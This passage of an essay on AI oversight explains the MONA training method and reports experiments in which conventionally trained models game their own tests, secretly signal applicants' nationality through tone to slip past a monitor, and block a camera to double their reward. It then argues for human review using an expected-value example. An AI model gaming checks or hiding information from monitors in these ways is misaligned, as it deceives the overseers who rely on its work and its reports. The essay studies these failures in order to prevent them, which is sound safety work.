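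Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise its total reward over all the steps of a task:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ.

It can therefore learn to do something at step 1 that makes a high reward easier to get at step 5, even if nobody would want it to. With MONA, each step *t* earns only

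*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward and *a*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Later rewards have no effect on how training judges the current step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that pays off later.

The first of three experiments closely resembles an agent choosing its own target. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a program and then write the program. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough, and then scored the program by whether it passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, so almost any program would pass. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, thorough set. With MONA,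 it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the thorough set. A charity's agent that picks a call count in step 3 and passes its own check in step 5 does something similar, whether or not training taught it to.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and performed about as well as possible without it.

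In the third, a simple agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as its designers intended. Good behaviour was still possible with a lot of noise added to the overseer's estimates, but the agent then had to plan a few steps ahead to do the task well.

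The method stopped working when approval depended on what happened next. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the signal affected the copy's decision. So the overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without using its results. The charity worker could still measure loneliness after a month and decide whether to continue the project, but couldn't use the measurement to reward the agent.

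Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has drawbacks. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, helped by a move that experts first took for a blunder (move 37 of the second game). An agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Similarly, an agent that earns approval only for charitable goals a person already finds promising will avoid some terrible ideas but also miss some excellent ones, including goals nobody has thought of.

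MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a persuasive but wrong answer. Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can teach this. MONA makes the problem smaller by dividing it into steps, but a person still has to be able to judge each one. A person can judge a step like "phone 20 people on this list", but probably not one like "reduce loneliness". Farquhar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for future agents whose strategies people can't follow.

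### Who should have the last word?

If people approve dangerous commands that software would have stopped, why should a person be able to overrule a capable model at all? The off-switch game suggests an answer based on how the model would decide when to ignore the person.

Suppose the goal from the earlier example, worth +10 if good and −30 if bad, goes to a reviewer who approves half of bad goals and rejects a tenth of good ones. The model assigns the goal a 95% chance of being good. It therefore calculates that acting immediately is worth 9.5 − 1.5 = 8 and waiting for review is worth 8.55 − 0.75 = 7.8, so it acts. If the true chance is 70%, acting is worth −2, while review would have been worth 6.3 − 4.5 = 1.8. Skipping review therefore loses 3.8, whereas it would have gained only 0.2 if the model's confidence had been justified. With these numbers, always waiting is better unless the model's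 confidence is justified more than 95% of the time.

The comparison depends on the reviewer. Review would add little protection if the reviewer approved nearly everything, and much good would be lost if they rejected half the good goals. But the comparison does show that a model that skips review only when it is confident is not safe, because an overconfident model will skip review too often. The Epoch AI experiments are a reason to expect overconfidence, since the models' reports made their methods look better than they were.

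Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other values during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

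OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, deals more directly with self-chosen goals. Its 2025 versions tell models not to act solely to benefit humanity unless someone has explicitly instructed them to. They also say that before a model works on its own for a long time, it should agree with the user on limits, including which smaller goals it may pursue. The charity worker's "make the world better" would count as an explicit instruction, but it sets no limits, so under the second rule the agent should propose some and get the worker's agreement before it spends anything.

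In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about who should make decisions in the longer term. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

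Amodei responded in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but an agent that chooses charitable goals falls between his two cases. A self-driving car goes where its passenger tells it to, whereas the charity worker's agent chooses the goal itself, and other people have to live with its choice. Still, deciding for one charity with $2,000 is far from governing anyone. The case for letting the agent decide is stronger when the choice is small and easy to reverse and someone can check the outcome. It is weaker for a national health budget, even if the same model would probably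 make both decisions equally well.

"A human has the last word" also doesn't specify which human. The charity worker knows what the charity can afford, but would have to ask a particular 80-year-old whether they want a stranger to phone. If the agent's first message asks people whether they want a weekly call, and the agent phones only those who say yes, each person can review the part of the plan that affects them.
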